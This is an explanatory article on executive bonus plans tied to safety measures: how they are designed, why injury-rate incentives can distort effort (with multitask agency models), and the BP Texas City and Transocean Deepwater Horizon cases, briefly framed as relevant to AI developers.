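# Executive pay tied to safety targets: how it is designed, gamed and overridden, and what this means for AI developers

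## How a safety-linked pay plan works

Safety-linked executive pay ties part of senior managers' pay to safety results, such as the number of injured workers, the number of spills or fires, or the outcome of an inspection. It is most common in oil and gas, electricity and other industries where routine work can kill people. Executives decide how much to spend on maintenance, staffing and training, and how hard to push for output. If their pay rewards only profit, they have a personal reason to cut back on precautions, and a safety target gives them a reason not to. The strength of that reason depends on the plan's details, because safety usually affects only a small part of their pay. The same details would matter at companies that develop AI, which face a similar choice between releasing a system quickly and testing it more first.

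### The package and the people who set it

A senior executive at a large listed company usually receives a fixed salary, an annual bonus and a long-term award. The bonus, also called a short-term incentive, is cash for one year's results. Long-term awards are shares or options that become the executive's own ("vest") only after some years. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met; often the only condition is that the executive stays at the company. With performance shares, the number delivered also depends on results. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, so it has value only if the share price rises.

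In Meridian Compensation Partners' *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (2025) of 200 large American companies, chief executives' long-term pay was on average 62% performance awards, 25% shares that vest with service and 13% options. Nearly all the performance awards run for three years, and the most common measure, used by 80% of companies, is shareholder return relative to other companies.

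These long-term awards rarely depend on safety, at least in North America. *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continues* (Summers, Kuk and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10% of companies in the United States and Canada used any environmental, social or governance (ESG) measure in long-term pay, against 70% in Europe. Surveys generally count safety as an ESG measure. So a safety target at an American company is nearly always part of the annual bonus.

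The compensation committee, a group of the company's directors, sets executive pay and decides what each award pays out. It normally hires pay consultants, who compare the company with its competitors and suggest measures and targets. Shareholders vote on executive pay at the annual meeting, but this "say on pay" vote is advisory, so a board that loses it can still pay the money. Boards do take notice of a poor result, partly because large investors and proxy advisers (firms that advise shareholders how to vote) look for an explanation the following year.

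American listed companies publish the terms in a proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before their meeting. The measures appear mainly in a section called the Compensation Discussion and Analysis, and the amounts in the Summary Compensation Table, according to *What Companies Reward*, a study of filings from 2023 to 2025 that Hodgson and Jones wrote for the Conference Board, a business research group. Private companies normally file no such document.

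### The bonus formula

Most boards commit themselves to a formula before the year begins. In FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025), a pay consultancy's review of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, 93% of companies did so, up from 83% in its 2019 edition. The formula has the same shape almost everywhere:

Bonus = salary × target percentage × (sum of weight × score over all measures) × any modifier

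The target percentage is the bonus, as a share of salary, that the executive earns for meeting every goal exactly. The scorecard lists the measures and their weights, which add up to 100%. Each measure has a threshold, the result at which it starts to pay; a target, at which it pays 100%; and a maximum, beyond which the payout stops rising. The payout increases gradually between those points. The maximum is 200% of the target payout at 68% of the companies FW Cook reviewed. Payouts at the threshold vary more, with 36% of companies starting at zero and 32% at half the target payout.

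Suppose an executive has a salary of $1 million and a target bonus of 150% of salary. The scorecard bases 80% of the bonus on financial results, 10% on strategic goals and 10% on safety. The company scores 120% on financial results, 100% on strategic goals and 0% on safety because it missed the safety threshold.

$1,000,000 × 150% × (0.80 × 120% + 0.10 × 100% + 0.10 × 0%) = $1,500,000 × 106% = $1,590,000

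The executive collects 6% more than the target bonus in a year of complete failure on safety. Full marks on safety would have added $150,000, but so would a financial score of 132.5% instead of 120%. If the financial score depends only on profit and reaches its 200% maximum at 9% above target, the median FW Cook found, then on a straight-line scale extra profit of about 1.1% of the target earns as much as the entire safety measure.

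The sum is an even smaller share of total pay once long-term pay is included. Median pay for an S&P 500 chief executive reached $16.8 million in 2024 (Kerber, 2025, *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*), and $150,000 is less than 1% of that.

### Weight, modifier, gate and milestone

Besides giving safety a weight, a pay plan can use a modifier, a gate or a safety milestone. A modifier raises or lowers the bonus after the committee has added up the scorecard. A gate is a condition the company must meet for any of the award to be paid. A safety milestone is a one-time result, such as a certification or a passed evaluation, on which an award depends.

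The table applies the same bad year to each design. If safety has no weight in the scorecard, its 10% goes to the financial measures, which brings the scorecard to 118% and the bonus to $1.77 million before any safety adjustment. The sizes of the modifier and the milestone award are illustrative.

| Form | Terms | Pay if safety is on target | Pay after the failure | Cost of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
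| Weight | 10% of the scorecard | $1,740,000 | $1,590,000 | $150,000 |
| Modifier | Up to 10% off the bonus | $1,770,000 | $1,593,000 | $177,000 |
| Gate | No bonus after a failure | $1,770,000 | $0 | $1,770,000 |
| Milestone | Separate $1 million share award | $2,770,000 | $1,770,000 | $1,000,000 |

Giving safety a weight in the bonus formula suits a board that wants steady, graded attention to safety alongside other goals. Poor safety results cost the executive the same amount in good and bad financial years, and the bonus earned from a strong profit can easily offset that loss.

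A 10% modifier looks much like a 10% weight in the table, but the amount it deducts rises with the financial score. The same modifier would have deducted $285,000 if the financial score had been 200%, but only $82,500 if it had been 50%. A modifier therefore deducts the most when the company has made the most money, which is also when a board might worry about what the company neglected in order to make it. How far a measure can move the payout matters more than whether it is called a modifier. FW Cook describes some modifiers that can change the payout by no more than 10% and others that can reduce it to zero. Modifiers are becoming more common. Among companies with strategic measures, a category that can include safety, 27% used those measures as modifiers in the 2025 report, up from 18% three years earlier.

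Gates are for outcomes that no amount of profit should offset, typically a death or a major accident. A milder version limits the bonus without cancelling it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *E&S Metrics and Executive Compensation* (2022) describes "red line" terms that cap the overall payout if a worker dies. If the cap were the target bonus, the executive in the example would receive $1.5 million and lose $270,000. A full gate makes the entire bonus depend on one event and how the company classifies it, so a committee may hesitate to write such a term or to apply it.

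A milestone gives executives a reason to finish a particular piece of work. Drug companies with nothing yet to sell rely heavily on milestones because their boards learn more from clinical and regulatory progress than from revenue. Hodgson and Jones report that 62% of companies with revenue under $100 million used only non-financial measures in their 2025 bonus plans. Large companies mix milestones with ordinary measures. ConocoPhillips' *Executive management* page lists health, safety and environmental performance among the categories in the oil company's bonus, alongside financial results, operations and "strategic milestones". The weakness of a milestone is that it doesn't penalize failures that happen after it has been met and paid out. In the table, the failure costs the executive $1 million because it prevents the certification. If the same failure had happened a month after the company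 obtained the certificate and the shares vested, the executive would have lost nothing.

### What the safety score counts

The usual measure is the recordable injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work roughly that many hours in a year, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. Under US workplace rules, a case is broadly recordable if it leads to death, time off, restricted duties or medical treatment beyond first aid.

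Recordable injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

Six cases in 1,000,000 hours give a rate of 1.2 per 200,000 hours. Dividing by hours lets a board compare a small company with a large one, or a busy year with a quiet one. The rate does not account for severity, so a cut that needs stitches counts the same as a death.

In a small workforce, very few cases can determine the size of the bonus. Suppose the plan's target is a rate of 1.2 and its threshold, which pays half, is 1.5. With six cases in a million hours, the rate is 1.2 and the executive in the example earns the full $150,000 for safety. A seventh case raises the rate to 1.4 and cuts the payment to $100,000. An eighth raises the rate to 1.6, and the executive gets nothing for safety. At a company with 20 million hours, one case changes the rate by only 0.01.

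Injury rates are lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. Leading indicators measure the precautions meant to prevent it, such as the share of safety-critical repairs finished on time, the number of inspections, or how quickly managers act on reports of near misses. Fluor, an engineering and construction contractor, says it judges its safety performance by preventive action as well as outcomes, and that it reviews incidents for what could have happened as well as what did. Lagging indicators measure actual harm, which anyone with honest records can count. Leading indicators give earlier warning and remain useful at sites where accidents are rare, but counting inspections is useful only if the inspectors do them properly.

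Safety specialists also separate everyday injuries (falls, cuts, strained backs) from process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions and toxic releases. Gloves, handrails and careful driving reduce everyday injuries, but preventing explosions takes sound pipes, tested valves and working alarms. The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which first made safety bonuses notorious, was a failure of process safety. A plan can include process safety measures, such as a count of leaks of hazardous material, but readers can't tell whether it does from a proxy statement that lists only "safety, 10%".

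### How common these measures are, and what they weigh

Most of the recent counts come from consultancies that also advise boards on pay, and they group measures in different ways. FW Cook's 2025 report covers 250 of the largest American companies and mostly reflects bonuses for 2024. It found that 78% of them had at least one ESG measure in the annual bonus, and it puts health and safety at 36%. That 36% is almost certainly a share of the companies with ESG measures, because the same chart puts diversity measures at 79% in 2023, when only 73% of companies had any ESG measure. If so, about 28% of the 250 companies (36% of 78%) tied bonuses to health and safety. Meridian Compensation Partners' *S&P 500/ESG Incentive Practices* (2024) gives a lower figure, 22% of companies that use any social measure, which may reflect a wider group of companies or a narrower definition.

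The use of safety measures in pay plans varies widely between industries. Pearl Meyer's *Emerging 2026 Incentive Design Trends in the Oil and Gas Sector* (2025) covers 84 American oil and gas companies. In that sample, 61% of oilfield-service firms and roughly 40% or more of exploration and production companies used a safety measure.

Surveys usually report weights for broader groups of measures, so the usual weight of safety has to be inferred. WTW's *Organizations shift focus on ESG executive incentive metrics from prevalence to quality* (2025), a worldwide review by an advisory firm, gives the closest figures, a median weight of 5% for a single ESG measure and 20% for all ESG measures combined. This suggests that the 10% in the worked example is high. At 5%, an executive with a $1.5 million target bonus would earn $75,000 for a full score on safety.

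Estimates of the scorecard weight given to all non-financial measures combined differ, probably mostly because they cover different companies. FW Cook gives an average of 17% across all companies with a formula, including those that use only financial measures. Hodgson and Jones include only companies that use both kinds of measure and publish the split, and give about 30% for the S&P 500 and 25% for the Russell 3000, a much broader index. Both find that energy companies and utilities give non-financial measures more weight, about a third of the scorecard.

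Even at utilities, safety's own share of the bonus may be modest. *Short-term incentives in the utility industry* (Meng, Mustich and Wathen, 2026) followed 22 American utilities and found that the median weight on non-financial measures rose from about 20% in 2015 to 30% in 2025. It lists customer satisfaction, environmental impact and reliability as gaining ground, but not safety. Utilities also use many measures at once. If the 30% were split evenly among five measures, including safety, safety would count for 6%.

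### What the retreat from ESG has changed

Since 2024 many American companies have dropped or renamed the social and environmental goals in their pay plans, under political and legal pressure that fell hardest on diversity programmes. Among the companies in FW Cook's sample that used ESG measures, the share with diversity measures fell from 79% in the 2023 report to 57% in 2025. The share with health and safety measures went from 38% to 34% and then to 36%. As a share of all 250 companies in the sample, health and safety measures stayed roughly flat, at about 28%, 26% and 28%.

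Those figures mostly predate the sharpest cuts. Corporate Board Member's *Security, DEI And Tariffs* reports that, in a sample of companies that filed in late 2025 and early 2026, 14% had removed a diversity or ESG goal, 36% had relabelled one, and only 6% still had a diversity goal. *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?*, a proxypro newsletter count of 80 large companies' 2026 proxy statements, found that sustainability was the category companies removed most often. The oil company bp removed its emissions measure from the annual bonus, though Carbon Tracker's *Assessment of remuneration plans disclosed in 2026* notes that it kept one in long-term pay.

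Companies that have cut ESG goals from their executive pay plans have mostly kept safety. Pearl Meyer describes oil and gas companies removing the term "ESG" and many of the goals under it while leaving safety in. Safety probably stayed because these industries were measuring it before the ESG label existed, and because accidents stop production and bring lawsuits, whatever shareholders think about climate or diversity.

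Relabelling can make a safety measure harder to interpret. Textron, which makes Cessna aircraft, had based 5% of its executives' annual bonus on diversity in hiring. Kerber reports that the company replaced this with a measure of progress on "safety, sustainability and an engaged, high-performance workforce". The new measure includes safety, but it combines three subjects in one score, so a good result on workforce engagement could make up for a bad year on injuries.

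## Why rewarding measured safety can distort effort

A board that pays its executives for a low injury rate usually wants a company that is unlikely to hurt anyone in any way. But executives can often lower the injury rate without improving other parts of safety. Economists have worked out when this happens and how much it matters, and their models apply to safety bonuses with little change.

The best-known statement of the problem is Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Kerr collected examples of politicians, soldiers, doctors, professors and factory workers doing what their organisations rewarded instead of what those organisations wanted. Gibbons's (2001) survey of the economics of incentives, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, picks out the two causes that Kerr thought most important: employers like simple numbers that look objective, and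 they give too much weight to the parts of a job that are easy to see. Both apply to safety, because an injury rate is a simple number and nobody can see the explosions that good maintenance prevents.

Gibbons adds some business cases. Heinz, the food company, paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, at some cost to the company. Sears paid its auto mechanics based on the profit from repairs, and the mechanics talked customers into work their cars didn't need. Sears dropped the plan in 1992, when California officials were preparing to close its repair business in the state.

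### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this kind of problem mathematically by giving the employee several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used a model of this type to describe performance measures by their distortion (how far they push effort in the wrong direction) and their risk (how much luck affects them). Gibbons sets out the simplest version, which needs only a little algebra.

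Suppose a manager can put effort a₁ into preventing minor injuries and effort a₂ into preventing disasters. The model has four parts:

Value to the company = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

Measured result = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

Cost of the effort to the manager = ½(a₁² + a₂²)

Pay = s + b × measured result

Here s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate. Each f is the value of one kind of effort, and each g is how strongly that effort moves the measure. Luck affects the value and the measure too, but it averages out for a manager who doesn't mind risk.

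The manager chooses first. One more unit of injury prevention earns the manager bg₁ and takes extra effort equivalent to a₁ in pay, so the manager stops at a₁ = bg₁. The same reasoning gives a₂ = bg₂ for disaster prevention. Neither choice depends on f₁ or f₂, because the manager's bonus depends only on the measure, however much disaster prevention is worth to the company.

The board then picks the bonus rate that makes the value produced, minus the cost of effort, as large as possible. (The salary drops out because it only moves money from one side to the other.) With the manager's choices filled in, that net gain is

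b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

and it is largest when

b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) ÷ (g₁² + g₂²)

or f·g/|g|² in vector notation.

Suppose that a unit of disaster prevention is worth ten times as much as a unit of injury prevention, so f = (1, 10), and that the bonus depends only on the injury rate, so g = (1, 0). The best bonus rate is then 1. The manager puts one unit of effort into preventing injuries and none into preventing disasters, which produces a value of 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If the board could observe effort directly, it would ask for one unit on injuries and ten on disasters, which would produce a value of 101 at a cost of 50.5, for a net gain of 50.5. The best possible injury bonus therefore captures about 1% of the available net gain.

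A higher bonus rate makes this worse. At a rate of 2, the manager works twice as hard on injuries and the net gain falls to zero, because the extra effort costs more than it is worth. At a rate of 3, the company and the manager are jointly worse off than with no bonus.

Changing the measure helps far more. If it responded equally to both kinds of effort, so that g = (1, 1), the best rate would be 5.5 and the net gain 30.25, about 60% of the maximum. The manager would still put too much effort into preventing minor injuries (5.5 units, against an ideal of 1) and too little into preventing disasters (5.5 against 10). Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives the general rule that the share of the possible gain a plan captures is the square of the cosine of the angle between f and g. In the injury-only plan, that angle is about 84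 degrees, almost a right angle.

The value of a safety measure in a pay plan depends on which actions it encourages. Gibbons credits Baker with showing why it is a mistake for a board to choose a measure because it has tracked overall safety well in the past. Two numbers can rise and fall together because the same outside events affect both, or (to take a safety example) because well-run companies tend to have both fewer injuries and fewer explosions. Once pay depends on the injury rate, managers can lower it without improving whatever prevents explosions.

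Noise in a safety measure matters, but less than what the measure captures. For a manager who dislikes risk, Budde's formula adds a term, rσ², to the denominator, where r is the manager's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the example, a value of 1 for this term halves the gain from the injury bonus. But a measure that captured only disaster prevention would still do better than an injury count with no noise until its own term reached 99. A board that prefers injury rates because they are precise may therefore give up much of the gain it could get from a noisier measure of disaster prevention.

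### When the tasks compete for attention

In the model so far, an injury bonus neither helps nor harms disaster prevention, because the model assumes that more work on one task doesn't make the other harder. Gibbons points out that the case where it does may be important. Managers, maintenance crews and safety staff all have limited time.

One more term adds competition between the two kinds of prevention, making the cost of effort ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ka₁a₂. When k is positive, each hour spent preventing injuries raises the cost of an hour spent preventing disasters. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without a bonus, because they care about it or take pride in it. Suppose that, even without a bonus, the manager values each unit of either kind of prevention at 2, and that k is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the board raises the bonus for low injury rates.

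| Bonus rate | Effort on injuries | Effort on disasters | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.0 |

A bonus rate of 1 doubles the effort on injuries and halves the effort on disasters. The measured result keeps improving while the company becomes less safe. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate, a small bonus helps in this example only if f₁ is greater than k × f₂. With disaster prevention worth ten times as much as injury prevention, k has to be below 0.1, so even mild competition between the tasks makes the bonus harmful.

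They give an extreme example in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure care, and a job done with no care is worthless. The builder will work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and is indifferent to how those hours are divided between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, gives the builder a reason to put every hour into speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk and the finishing date is easy to measure.

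The effect reverses if the tasks help each other. A supervisor who gets workers to report small hazards may hear about a corroded pipe as well as a loose handrail. If k is −0.5 and the manager this time has no motivation apart from pay, the best injury bonus produces half a unit of disaster prevention for every unit of injury prevention, and captures 24 of a possible 74, about a third. Budde makes the general point that a measure that looks badly matched to the goal can still work if the effort it brings out is close to what the company wants.

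The case for injury-based bonuses depends heavily on whether the work that prevents everyday injuries also prevents disasters, which is an empirical question. The answer probably varies within a single company. Hazard reporting may help prevent both, but money spent on gloves and walkways can't be spent on replacing valves.

The payout scale can also distort the timing of effort. Gibbons notes that when a bonus doesn't rise evenly with results, the incentive changes during the year depending on the results so far. If an injury in June cuts the safety payment to zero, the executive has no safety pay left to protect for the rest of the year.

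### Safety pay against all other pay

Safety bonuses also compete with the other incentives in an executive's pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that when tasks compete, an employer can encourage one by rewarding it more or by rewarding the others less. The size of a safety bonus therefore means little unless it is compared with what the executive can earn by neglecting safety.

An executive might own $10 million of company shares and be eligible for $150,000 for a full safety score. A decision that raises the share price by 2%, such as postponing a plant shutdown for maintenance, adds $200,000 to the value of those shares. The executive gains $50,000 overall even if the decision is certain to lose them the entire safety payment.

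Losing the safety payment is usually far from certain. If postponing the work raises the chance of losing it from 20% to 30%, the expected cost is only $15,000. At the more typical weight of 5%, a price rise of only 0.75% would match the full safety payment.

Owning shares does give executives a reason to fear disasters, because a disaster can destroy much of a company's value. One that halved the share price would cost this executive $5 million. But the decision that brings the 2% gain is still profitable for the executive, on average, unless it raises the chance of such a disaster by about 4 percentage points. If it raised the chance by 1 point, the executive would still gain money on average, even though workers and neighbours would face a serious added danger.

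This calculation assumes that executives care only about money. Most also care about their workers, their reputation and the risk of prosecution, so the calculation shows only the direction in which their pay pushes them.

### Evidence from companies under earnings pressure

There is good evidence that financial targets affect safety. Ozel and Caskey (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied American companies whose managers were trying to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. Missing a forecast tends to lower the share price, so managers who expect to fall slightly short have a strong reason to increase profit a little before the reporting period ends.

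The study linked US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) injury records for individual workplaces, such as factories and distribution centres, to their parent companies' accounts. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the records covered 2002 to 2011 and gave more than 35,000 yearly observations from 868 companies. The sample excluded financial firms, where physical injuries are rare, and regulated companies, which outside bodies already oversee.

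Researchers can't directly observe how much pressure managers feel, so Ozel and Caskey inferred it from how each company's earnings compared with the forecast. They sorted companies into those that missed the forecast by a lot, missed it narrowly, met it or beat it by no more than two cents a share, and beat it by more. Companies that only just reach the forecast are the most likely to have squeezed costs or pushed workers harder to get there.

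Those companies had a median injury rate of 4.24 cases per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 for the other groups combined. After allowing for other differences between companies, the gap was between 5% and 15%. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017), a university summary, puts it at roughly 12%.

The companies' accounts suggest two ways this happened. Output per employee was higher at companies that just met forecasts, and a 10% rise in it was associated with about 1% more injuries than in the other groups. Injuries were also higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and oversight. This second link is less direct because companies don't report safety spending separately, so the researchers had to use the broad category instead.

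The study is observational, and companies don't narrowly meet forecasts at random. Still, general financial health doesn't easily explain the pattern. Struggling companies tend to miss forecasts and thriving ones tend to beat them, yet both had fewer injuries than companies that narrowly met theirs. Some companies will also have met the forecast by luck rather than by squeezing, which would make the measured gap smaller than the true effect.

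The researchers did not examine pay plans, so their result reflects all the reasons managers have to please the market, including fear of losing their jobs. The result also covers only ordinary workplace injuries and does not show whether the same companies neglected precautions against disasters. It seems likely that they did, because such neglect may go unnoticed for years, but this is an inference.

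Other research also links financial pressure to worse safety. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Qian and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who bet on a falling share price. It also describes a 2020 finding that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took listed companies private, which removes the quarterly forecasts. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found more injuries at companies that were short of cash or deeper in debt, and that company value falls when injuries rise. Savings that please shareholders this quarter may therefore eventually lose them money.

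Ozel and Caskey found that the link was weaker under certain conditions:

- where unions had a large presence (injury rates at the companies under pressure were more than 6% lower);
- in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation insurance (4.8% lower);
- at companies that relied more on government contracts, for which officials check bidders' safety records.

Unions limit what managers can ask of workers, and insurance premiums and lost contracts make injuries expensive for the company. None of these works through executive pay. A board could conclude that a rule or a direct cost does more to protect safety than a small bonus, though the study did not compare them.

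### What boards can do about it

Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer is to keep incentives weak. They point to American fast-food chains, where a franchise owner keeps at least 90% of sales after royalties. The manager of a near-identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus based on sales or profit. In their view, chains don't offer one because a manager chasing sales would neglect things that are important but hard to measure, such as the long-term value of the business.

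This argument implies that when something important goes unmeasured, incentives should be weak on everything the company can measure, including profit and the share price. The small weight that most bonus plans give to safety limits the damage from a poor measure, but it fits the theory only if the financial incentives are weak too. A 5% weight on injuries combined with a large holding of shares is nearly the opposite of what the theory recommends.

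The more consistent response is to reduce the reward for speed and profit directly. If the executive above held $5 million of shares, the 2% price rise would be worth $100,000. That is less than the $150,000 safety payment, so a decision certain to forfeit the payment would leave the executive worse off. A board could also make the annual bonus rise less steeply with profit. Halving the slope would double the extra profit needed to make up for a lost safety payment.

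Shareholders use strong incentives to get executives to pursue profit, so a company that weakens them may make less profit or lose executives to competitors. Smaller shareholdings also reduce what an executive loses in a disaster, so the change helps most when executives face some other penalty for safety failures.

Boards can also split the work between jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. For safety, this would mean a senior official on a fixed salary who controls inspections and can stop work without losing pay. The split can never be complete at the top of a company, because the chief executive still sets the safety official's budget. Strict rules, such as a ban on restarting a plant before an inspection, can serve some of the same purpose without requiring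 anyone to measure how careful the managers are.

Gibbons discusses an alternative, in which someone judges the employee's whole contribution. At Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for paying workers by the piece, about half of a worker's pay is a bonus based on supervisors' opinions of the worker's cooperation and dependability. Some evidence suggests that boards judge chief executives in a similar way. Gibbons cites work by Hayes and Schaefer showing that the part of a chief executive's cash pay that current results can't explain helps predict the company's later results, which suggests that directors know things the published measures don't capture.

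Directors could in principle use their own judgement to reward disaster prevention, since they can ask about overdue repairs or talk to the engineers. But no court can enforce a promise to pay for work that directors judge to be good, so the promise holds only while the board values its reputation for fairness more than the money it could save by breaking it. Directors also have to investigate to tell good prevention from luck, because a plant that has avoided disaster looks much the same either way.

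## Why injury rates and accident-free years say little about disasters

Everyday injuries and disasters mostly have different causes, so a company can get better at preventing one while getting worse at preventing the other. A fall or a cut usually has one immediate cause, such as a wet floor or a missing guard. A refinery explosion usually requires several protections to fail together. For example, an instrument gives a false reading, an alarm doesn't sound, and a safety valve releases fuel where it can ignite. Any one of these protections can be broken for months without anyone getting hurt, because the others still work.

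Suppose a plant has three independent protections against a fire. Each fails one time in ten, and the plant needs them ten times a year. All three fail together once in 1,000 occasions, or about once a century. If poor maintenance doubles each failure rate to one in five, this happens once in 125 occasions, or about every 12 years. The risk of a fire becomes eight times higher without any change in the injury rate.

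Some causes of falls, such as tired workers and careless supervision, can also cause explosions, so a high injury rate may be a warning about both. A low rate is much weaker evidence that a disaster is unlikely, as BP and Transocean both found.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the accident. Workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while it was rising, and a high-level alarm didn't go off. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour ignited, probably at an idling truck. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of them only 121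 feet from the equipment.

Over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. The stack had also released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. Such events count toward the injury rate only if they hurt someone.

The refinery's bonus plan weighted cost control at 50% and safety at 10%. For 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Managers' individual performance contracts, which also affected their pay, counted deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents but included no process safety measures. The refinery tracked process safety, including equipment inspections and relief valve tests, but left the results out of its bonus calculations.

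The refinery did very well on the measure that affected pay. In July 2004 its managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the injury rate was the "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year, and BP's version of the rate counted each death as a single case.

On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". He also praised their safety work for prompting a senior BP executive to raise the site's bonus scores.

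Many people at the refinery were much more worried. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They also found that managers paid close attention to individual safety because it counted for or against them while they were in the job. Saving money on equipment was more acceptable, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

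The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held off because injury rates had improved. A poor safety measure can therefore do harm by misleading executives, even if nobody changes their behaviour to earn a bonus.

After the explosion, BP followed the Board's advice and set up an independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious process safety problems at each. In a passage that Izundu quoted in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, the panel concluded that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable.

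*BP Baker Panel Report* (Brazier, 2007) reproduces the panel's ten main recommendations, which include strengthening accountability for process safety at every level of management and monitoring process safety with a combined set of leading and lagging indicators. BP relied on performance contracts to hold managers to its plans, and these contracts helped determine their bonuses, so stronger accountability would probably have had to include pay.

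### Transocean's "best year"

Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion on the rig on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. In its proxy statement a year later, the company described 2010 as "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Transocean (2011) quoted the claim in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wanted to know the basis for it.

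Safety made up 25% of the Transocean executives' bonus, a much larger share than at Texas City. Half of the safety score came from the recordable injury rate and half from a "total potential severity rate". To calculate the severity rate, the company scored each incident by how badly it could have turned out, from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and divided the total by hours worked. The figures below come from an amended annual report that Transocean filed after the SEC pressed it for more detail.

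| Measure | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Recordable injury rate | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Potential severity rate | 34.0 | 41.5 | 35.4 |

The injury rate fell each year as the number of deaths rose. In 2010 it was slightly worse than its target of 0.73, which set that part of the safety bonus at 95.2% of the target payout. The severity rate was better than its target of 38.0, which set the other part at 134.8%. The two averaged 115%, so the formula would have paid the executives 15% more than their target for safety in the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

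This happened because the disaster was a small part of the totals. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 recordable cases. Nine of those cases were deaths from the disaster, and without them the rate would have been about 0.70. The two other people who died worked for other companies, so the count excludes them.

The severity rate was meant to give more weight to dangerous events, but the explosion added little to it. If the company scored the nine deaths separately, they would account for 270 of the year's 7,133 points, less than 4%. If it scored the explosion as a single incident, the total would be 30 points, or 0.4%. Either way, the scale has no level above one death, so an incident that could kill everyone on a rig gets no more points than one that could kill a single worker.

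Even the claim of a record year needs qualifying, because Transocean's severity rate for 2008 was originally 34.0, lower than in 2010. In 2009 the company changed its method to ignore mitigating factors, which would have raised the 2008 rate to 43.5.

The 4% fall in the injury rate, from 0.77 to 0.74, may have been luck. If injuries happen independently, a count of about 150 typically varies by around 12, or 8%, from chance alone. On Transocean's payout scale, a rate 8% better than target paid 140% and a rate 8% worse paid 80%, so luck could have changed the payment for this measure considerably.

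The compensation committee cut the payout for the injury rate to zero because of the deaths, leaving the safety payout at 67.4% of its target. The executives received 44.8% of their total target bonus, with about 17 percentage points coming from safety and the other 28 from introducing a new computer system. The company scored zero on cash flow and on the cost of new rigs.

Steven Newman, the chief executive, received a bonus of $374,062, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Newser's *Transocean Execs Land Fat Safety Bonuses*. If his bonus was split the same way, about $140,000 of it was for safety.

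Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the statement the corporate public relations blunder of the year. *Transocean* (2011), by the environmental group SkyTruth, urged the executives to give the money to charity. The company apologised on 4 April for wording that "may have been insensitive", but the National Wildlife Federation (2011) pointed out that it did not apologise for the bonuses themselves.

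The SEC spent months asking how Transocean calculated the two rates, how they compared with earlier years, and how the Deepwater Horizon compared with the company's other rigs. On the last point, Transocean eventually published the range of potential severity rates across its rigs, which ran from zero to 677.7.

### What a clean record can prove

A year without a disaster is normal even at a dangerous company, so a board that no longer trusts injury rates would not solve the problem by paying executives for disaster-free years instead. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without a process accident "is not necessarily an indication that all is well" and can make people complacent.

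Suppose one company has a disaster every 20 years on average and another has one every 200 years. A director doesn't know which of the two they are overseeing and thinks the odds are even. If disasters strike independently at a steady yearly rate r, the chance of n clean years in a row is

P(no disasters in n years) = e^(−rn)

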